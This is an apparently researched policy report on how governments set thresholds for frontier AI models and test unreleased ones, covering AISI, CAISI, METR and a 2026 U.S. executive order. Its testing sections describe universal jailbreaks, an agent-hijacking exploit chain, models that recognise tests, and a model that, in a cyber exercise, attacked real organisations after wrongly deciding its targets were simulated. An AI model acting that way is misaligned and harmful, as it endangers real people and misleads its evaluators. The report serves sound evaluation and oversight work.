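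A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns that more models could cross 10^26 training operations over time. The threshold would cover an inefficient model from a company well behind the leaders but not a more capable model trained with less compute.

A training-compute threshold meant to pick out the few leading developers should rise as they train larger models. One meant to catch a particular danger, such as a model that can guide a novice towards a biological weapon, should fall, because that ability takes less compute to reach every year and is no less harmful once better models exist. SB 53 takes the first approach and calls for definitions that keep to models "at the frontier". Under the second approach, if the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold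 each year, a threshold that started at 10^26 operations would have to drop below 5 × 10^23 within three years, and would by then cover many developers with no dangerous models.

### Measuring capability instead

Regulators could instead measure what training has achieved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a compute count, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods. But it does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, in which, as Kaplan notes, models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models could therefore have the same loss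 and very different abilities. The limits would also be voluntary, and no government has made them law.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), bases coverage on a model's advanced cyber capabilities. It tells several departments to develop a classified process for assessing those capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser. The amount of training compute is irrelevant, so a model trained with 10^25 operations could qualify if it were good enough at hacking, even if much bigger models without that skill did not.

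Selecting models by their scores on a secret test suits the danger better than selecting them by training compute, but someone has to run the model first. A developer can compare a planned training run with the threshold of 10^26 operations before buying any computing time, but can only guess how the finished model will score. The order lets developers ask for an assessment during development, but one test is not enough, because an early snapshot may score below the cutoff and a later version above it. Because participation is voluntary, the government may have no chance to test an unreleased model if its developer does not come forward.

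A benchmark measures only what its designers chose to include. Biden's definition of a dual-use model mentioned cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and evading human control. Trump's order covers only cyber capability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

A general capability score would not solve this, because a model's abilities vary across tasks. When Ho and colleagues used their single scale to predict individual benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text. A government that wants to cover several dangers will probably need a separate test for each, and will have to keep replacing the tests because most AI benchmarks become too easy for the leading models within years or even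 months.

The NSA has a good reason to keep its tasks secret, because developers could train on published tasks and foreign hackers would learn which skills worry the agency. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the level is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate". *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that the definition of a frontier model was still among the open questions in late July, eight weeks after Trump signed the order. The agency could keep the tasks secret and still publish the kinds of skill they test and the number of models above the level. This would show whether the category was growing, though it would not let anyone verify a particular decision.

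### Designation, and keeping a line up to date

Designation lets officials correct for cases where a compute threshold misclassifies a model. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. An efficient model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations can therefore still come under the stricter rules. But officials must first learn that the model exists, and before release the developer may be their only source.

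SB 53 lists factors for California's technology department to consider when it reviews the definitions each year, including whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether others can verify the result. A test based on compute does well on the first two and less well on the third. A classified benchmark does badly on all three, but it is the only one of these tests that measures a danger directly.

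Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together. A fairly low compute threshold could determine which models must be tested, and the results could determine which of them need stricter treatment. Developers would know early whether to expect a test, and a large but harmless model would face little beyond it. The EU AI Act comes closest to this, since its compute threshold only creates a presumption about capability. Some models of concern would still fall below the threshold, which is a reason to keep a power to designate individual models as well. More developers would have to pay for tests, however, and most of those tests would find nothing.

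Someone also has to be able to change the threshold quickly, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, according to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. The Commission can amend the European figure itself through a delegated act. California chose a slower route. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but the California State Assembly analysis records that amendments replaced this power with the department's yearly recommendations to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

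Where California draws the line matters well beyond the state. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It also credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois.

California may soon rely less on thresholds. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents this as a response to the lack of federal oversight. The baseline would cover efficient models that fall below a compute threshold. It would also apply to small companies that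 the $500 million threshold now exempts from the heaviest duties, so its cost would depend on how much it required of them.

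## How government testers examine an unreleased model

A threshold only identifies the models that deserve closer examination. CAISI does most of that work in the United States, and AISI does most of it in Britain. Neither agency can order a company to hand over a model, so every test requires an agreement with the company.

### The agreements

CAISI announced its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In return for access to the companies' new models, it would suggest ways to make them safer. By the end of that year, CAISI and AISI had jointly tested two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

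CAISI later renegotiated both earlier agreements, partly to reflect the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and on 5 May 2026 it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It reported more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since August 2024, but that count doesn't measure how thorough they were.

NIST says staff from other parts of the government may join the tests. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who specialise in AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which testers need when the tasks contain secrets. Executive Order 14409 has since added a classified cyber benchmark. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum time for a test and no requirement that the company wait for the result. NIST hopes for "voluntary product improvements".

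AISI also depends on voluntary access, which can end. It lost access for a time in autumn 2026 before regaining it.

Companies have their own reasons to take part, since an outside test is more believable than a company's praise of its own product. Another advantage, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, is that AISI can compare a new model with earlier ones like for like, because it has run the same cyber tests since 2023. Among unreleased models, a developer can do this only with its own.

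### What the testers receive

Testers usually work through an interface. Their software sends tasks to the company's servers and collects the answers, while the weights stay on those servers. This limits the risk of theft, but testers can use the model only in the ways the company allows. They may be unable to retrain it, for instance, which a thief with the weights could do.

The version of the model that government testers get depends on what they are testing. For cyber tests, they normally get the model without its cyber safeguards, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes as standard. To test the safeguards, they need the product as customers will see it, and preferably some knowledge of how the filters work. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and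 the written reasoning of the system that monitors users for dangerous biology questions.

Government agencies seldom publish the terms of a particular test. METR, the research non-profit, is more open about its own, so its work gives a better idea of what an outsider gets. For Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) tested before deployment, Anthropic provided:

- access through an interface for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible
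- the model's scores on 212 benchmarks
- answers to a questionnaire about its capabilities
- an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research and development inside Anthropic

A tester who can read a model's reasoning may see why it gave a wrong answer, for example because it misunderstood the task, ran out of time or recognised the exercise.

METR based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and on past trends, and used its own tests as a supplement. This was sensible with only ten days available, but it made the outside check depend heavily on what Anthropic chose to measure and share. Anthropic also reviewed and edited METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this and said it was not paid for the work.

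### The tasks

Cyber tests are the easiest to score. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of data (the "flag") on a computer system with a weakness, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges into four levels. The lowest is for people with technical skills but no security background, and the highest is for experts. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them. AISI gave models five runs at these tasks, with up to 50 million tokens each.

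Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps together. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must work its way through. One of them is the 32-step company network from its Mythos Preview test, which AISI calls "The Last Ones".

Testers cannot responsibly have a model make a biological or chemical weapon to see if it works, so they use substitute tasks. They ask the model why a laboratory experiment failed, or have it write a protocol for specialists to grade, and they compare its answers with those of people with doctorates. AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models already beat such experts at troubleshooting. But a novice with excellent instructions may still fail in the laboratory. Studies in which some beginners do harmless laboratory work with a model's help and others do it without give better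 evidence of whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, but they take much longer than the time available before most releases.

Testers in this field also measure a model's safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals on almost any dangerous question in a subject. AISI's experts took about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours to find one in another model released six months later.

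Autonomy tests measure how much a model can do without human guidance. AISI has tested whether models can carry out simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers, and their success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. METR focuses on whether models can do AI research, since a model that could improve its successors might speed up everything else. One of its tasks for Mythos 5.1 was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another was to carry out open-ended research and write a report.

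### What the published tests found

AISI's account of its April 2026 test of Mythos Preview is among the fullest a government has given of a model the public could not use. The model completed one range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. AISI warned against reading much into this failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the machinery.

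A month later, AISI tested a newer snapshot of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer snapshot also did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

By December AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger defences, and its designers left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through in every run they completed, by routes the designers had not planned. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through.

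| Tester and date | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones: 32 steps, about 20 hours for a person | Complete in 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Complete in 6 of 10 attempts |
| AISI, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Complete in 3 of 10 attempts |
| METR, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 38 of METR's hardest software tasks | Some solved that no public model METR had tested could do; no upper limit found |
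| AISI, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy: stronger defences, no planted weakness | Complete in every finished run |

These results count against part of the sceptics' case against Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence, including the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks without being treated as an emergency. AISI's tests show that the improvement was real and that other developers' models soon had similar or greater skill, but they can't establish whether Anthropic was right to hold its model back.

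### What changed because of the tests

The developer normally gets the results first, in private, so it can fix a flaw before others learn of it. Outsiders may never find out what a developer changed because of a test. The clearest public examples are from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two agencies.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and acts for its user, and continued to attack it after its release in July 2025. Its engineers found two ordinary software flaws that looked useless at first because of OpenAI's other defences, then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and would have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

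AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which led to changes in the software and filters. Government testers also found a way to disguise harmful conversations from Anthropic's filters. Anthropic decided that patching that one trick would not be enough and restructured its safeguards. Voluntary tests are best at producing changes like these, which are modest compared with stopping a release, because the company wants to know about the flaw and fixing it is a small burden.

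The tests have also changed what governments expect. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Capabilities would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, though AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

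### Thirty failures

A success in a test is easy to interpret: the model can do the task, at least under those conditions. Failures are harder. Suppose a model tries to break into a system 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians commonly treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

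p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation on the right is called the rule of three. For 30 failures it gives 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%, so a model that has failed 30 times in a row may still succeed almost one time in ten.

A low success rate can be enough for an attacker, who may need to succeed only once. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Making 100 tries may only require leaving a program running.

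| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

A tester who wants to rule out a 1% success rate needs to see about 300 attempts in a row fail. Few testers can run that many attempts at a long task. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its cyber ranges, so 300 attempts could use 30 billion tokens.

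Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The earlier Mythos Preview snapshot's three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The newer snapshot succeeded six times in ten, but if the two were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier snapshot had never solved that range.

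AISI reduces this problem by counting steps as well as complete takeovers. A model that fails ten times but reaches step 30 each time is closer to success than one that stops at step 5, but a pass-or-fail score would hide the difference. The average number of steps is a more informative way to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 than the three complete takeovers.

Step counts also help explain why abilities can seem to appear suddenly. If we simplify by giving a model the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps, it needs a 96.3% chance at each step to finish the whole attack three times in ten, and a 98.4% chance to finish six times in ten. Because this small gain in reliability doubles the number of complete attacks, a model that looks fairly harmless on a long task may finish it regularly after one more update.

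These calculations assume that the test works properly. If the testers gave the model a broken tool, all 300 attempts could fail for the same reason, and a criminal with a working tool might succeed on the first try.

### Too little effort, too little time

Tests most often miss things because testers don't draw out everything the model can do. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's compute limit, and AISI stated its conclusion as a minimum, that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

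An upper limit on a model's abilities is much harder to establish. For a quick test of Mythos 5, METR (2026) chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping the model would fail enough of them to show where its abilities ended, but the model solved too many. METR would have needed harder tasks that were ready to use, and these take time to write and check. It relied instead on other evidence, including past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also saw the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, which a benchmark score would not show.

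The shortage of hard tasks is getting worse. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. AISI had the same trouble with its cyber ranges. Less than eight months after reporting on the first model to finish The Last Ones, it reported that two models had solved its hardest range.

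A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools and one budget, so later improvements can make it outdated. The newer snapshot of Mythos Preview arrived only a month after the first results. The American agreements also provide for tests after release, which helps as long as the developer can still withdraw the model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Its training data contain many descriptions of AI evaluations, and test environments often look artificial, with invented company names and a secret placed where the model will easily find it. This matters less for tests of skill, provided the model is trying. It matters a great deal for tests of whether a model will, for instance, deceive its users or sabotage a task, because good behaviour during a test the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour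 elsewhere. METR (2026) raised this in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, as something that might weaken the company's assessment of the model.

AISI had the reverse problem in July 2026, when a model behaved badly and apparently believed that nothing was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, as it normally did, because a real attacker would have it too. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. If that was the true rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Models also broke into real systems during companies' own tests.

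AISI's researchers then recreated the test in a simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though Mythos 5 showed the problem most strongly.

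These findings are the testers' best reply to the objection that we can learn nothing from a model's behaviour in a simulation. If a model can convince itself that real people are simulated, its belief is a poor excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. However, this argument gives no reason to trust a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test.

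AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that before AISI resumed most of its testing around the end of September, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. These precautions were clearly necessary, but they may make the tests less realistic, because an attacker's model will have open internet access and nobody trying to stop it.

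### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Testers can also examine a company's argument instead of its model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their developer's intentions. Anthropic argued that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm. It thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. Its evidence included experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. It also expected its monitoring and other controls to limit much of the damage if it was wrong.

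Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

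The reason the risk is low matters as much as the conclusion that it is low. Good safeguards might still work in a more capable model, but limited ability protects only until the next model is more capable, which by AISI's estimates does not take long. If the methods also cannot detect a rise in risk, the company could publish the same conclusion after it was no longer true.

METR disclosed the review's limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

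Anthropic had already conceded some of the same points. It acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that dangerous traits may change suddenly as models grow. So the disagreement is about how much confidence is still justified given these limitations.

METR responded to the limited access by getting more. In November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to tell readers about any removals and whether they affected its findings. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from models that do AI research, and added that the mid-July models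 had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different dangers, so comparing them does not show exactly how much the extra access helped.

Testers need reliable methods as well as access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or has only taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role but worries that plans to have them "verify" and "audit" companies are premature, since companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could check. For now, testers can give a government a fairly firm answer about whether a model can break into a network, but whether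 the model can be trusted is a matter of judgement for experts who may not have seen all the evidence.

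## The United States review before release under Executive Order 14409

CAISI tests models under agreements that it negotiates with each developer. Executive Order 14409 added a second route in June 2026 for models that are unusually good at hacking. The order does not mention CAISI and gives the leading role to the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

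### What the order provides

The review is in section 3 of the order. Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to produce a classified benchmark of cyber ability and a voluntary framework for developers within 60 days. They had to consult, among others, NIST and the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House's cybersecurity office.

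In the Federal Register text of the order, the NSA director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model is above it, but most commentators assume the director does this too.

A developer that uses the framework can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
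- choose those partners together with the government

The access comes with conditions to protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.

Section 3 ends with a clause providing that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot rely on section 3 to demand a licence, but the clause does not ban licensing under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers officials have under those laws. A company could not enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no rights against the government.

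| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps develop the benchmark. Its director sets the threshold |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises the NSA director, sent the draft framework to companies, and receives the customer lists from which trusted partners come |
| CISA | Helps develop the benchmark and the framework, and advises the NSA director |
| Treasury | Helps develop both, and leads the creation of a clearinghouse for software flaws |
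| CAISI | Tests models under its own agreements. The order gives it no separate role |

### Counting back from a release

If a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027, the government can have access for up to 30 days before that, from as early as 30 January. That period includes 20 weekdays, about twice the ten business days that METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over the model on 22 February would still be acting within the order.

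The window ends at the limited release, not the public one. The order sets no minimum gap between the two, so the company could open the model to everyone on 2 March, or wait until 1 April and give partners a month to report problems first.

A model that never leaves the company has no release date from which to count back the window for government access. Its developer may ask whether it is above the threshold, but the order does not call for government access to it. Even when a model does go to partners, the government may get access only after the developer's employees have started using it. Anthropic's employees began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and partners got it on 7 April. If the order had been in force, the window could have opened on 8 March, twelve days after employees began using the model. Anthropic voluntarily showed the model to government testers before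 the limited release.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, writes that he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns. Technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block. Trump signed the revised order on 2 June without a ceremony.

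Some people in the industry wanted to cut the draft's 90-day window to 14 days, and Trump settled on 30. BGR found only one other notable change, a requirement that the framework's drafters also consult the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, since the signed order was "practically the same document".

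The White House presented the order as a limited measure. In a social media post that PBS quotes, it said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and argued that doing so would have a chilling effect on free speech and innovation.

### The framework of August 2026

According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the National Cyber Director's office sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the companies jointly sent back edits. On Monday 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework had been complete by the previous weekend's deadline but would not describe its contents. When asked about secrecy, the official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

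The next day officials went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The government has not published a list of participants, so this is the best available evidence of who they are.

What the public knows of the framework comes from people who attended these meetings or heard about them. Their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) include these points:

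- The framework covers closed models if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

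Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a late version gives the most up-to-date results, but it leaves the developer little time to fix any serious problem without postponing the launch.

Nolan interprets the limit on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework affects internal deployment, which the order does not regulate, and a developer's engineers could lose access to their best coding model for a month. But the limit may apply only to the copy under review, and the published accounts do not make clear which reading is correct.

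The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds. The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, and the case for review is strongest for open ones. Nolan points out that the exclusion also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies would be unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA anyway, so the exclusion matters mainly for American open models, which the government could have examined.

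The clearest known case of government review is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out before the framework was complete. Before the limited launch in June, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities and told officials who the first partners were.

Documents that the government later listed in court proceedings show that the process continued. They include 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, about which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The first is from the day before OpenAI announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The public list does not name any model, and several messages may concern the same one, so the public cannot tell how many models have gone through the process.

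### The lawsuit over the text

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone obtain federal records unless an exemption applies. It also asked about the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

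Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that although the order provides for a classified benchmark, nothing in it makes the framework secret, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies. The group asked the court for a quick decision because new models were already going through the review and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules.

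A week later more than two dozen organisations made the same request in a letter. Semafor reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable AI rules, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the free-market R Street Institute.

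The government released its first records in mid-September, 132 pages from the science office. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely redacted, but they showed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite that agreement.

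The refusal came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its list of 30 records, all of which it withheld in full:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege for internal advice |
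| Draft executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privilege for internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government has a reasonable case for withholding the 28 messages. It says that companies drew the partners from confidential customer lists, and a public list of organisations with early access to a hacking model would also help anyone who wanted to steal the model.

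The case for withholding the framework itself looks weaker. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. The privilege for internal deliberations normally protects advice that officials receive before they decide, so it does not easily cover a finished document. The privilege for communications with the president is broader and may serve the government better. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

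On legal authority, the government identified only the draft order of 24 May, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. The lack of anything further matters less because a president needs no special law to ask companies for early access to their models, though the government does need legal authority to compel them.

### The accord with AI chief executives

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He planned to appoint someone to oversee it and suggested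 a committee of about ten people to monitor the whole effort.

The reported terms contain no specific promise about unreleased models, such as giving the government access before a release, waiting for a test result or holding back a model that fails. The companies' internal controls could cover unreleased models, but each company designs its own. The accord could still be useful if the auditors examined models during development and had enough access to do it well. One obstacle is that companies do not yet make standard safety claims for an auditor to check, as Ajeya Cotra has argued.

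Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed instead of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies already had some of the promised measures in place. The text also suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Rugaber and colleagues quote Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thought the accord balanced innovation and regulation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, replied that only legal liability, regulation and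 a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

### Who checks the NSA

The NSA director sets the standard for a covered model and, on the usual reading, also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the process has both the responsibility and the expertise to catch a mistake. A threshold that is too high lets dangerous models escape review, while one that is too low delays harmless models needlessly.

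The director must consult several other officials, though all of them work for the same president. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, says that classified criteria do not go through the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

There is still a good argument for involving the NSA, which knows a great deal about how capable attackers work, much of it secret. But it also belongs to the part of government that wants to use these models. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An agency that depends on a developer's goodwill for its own tools may be reluctant to give that developer bad news.

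Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, act as third-party assessors, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government divides the work in a similar way when it approves cloud computing services. The centres are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

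The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. They work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might not press a disagreement very far. They could still find technical errors, such as a benchmark task that a model can pass without real hacking skill. Liu accepts that another step takes time and money. Checking each model separately would use up some of the 30 days, but the centres could avoid this by checking the benchmark itself in advance. Publishing criteria for partners looks like the easier reform, since a criterion such as "operates a regional power grid" reveals nothing about the NSA's tests.

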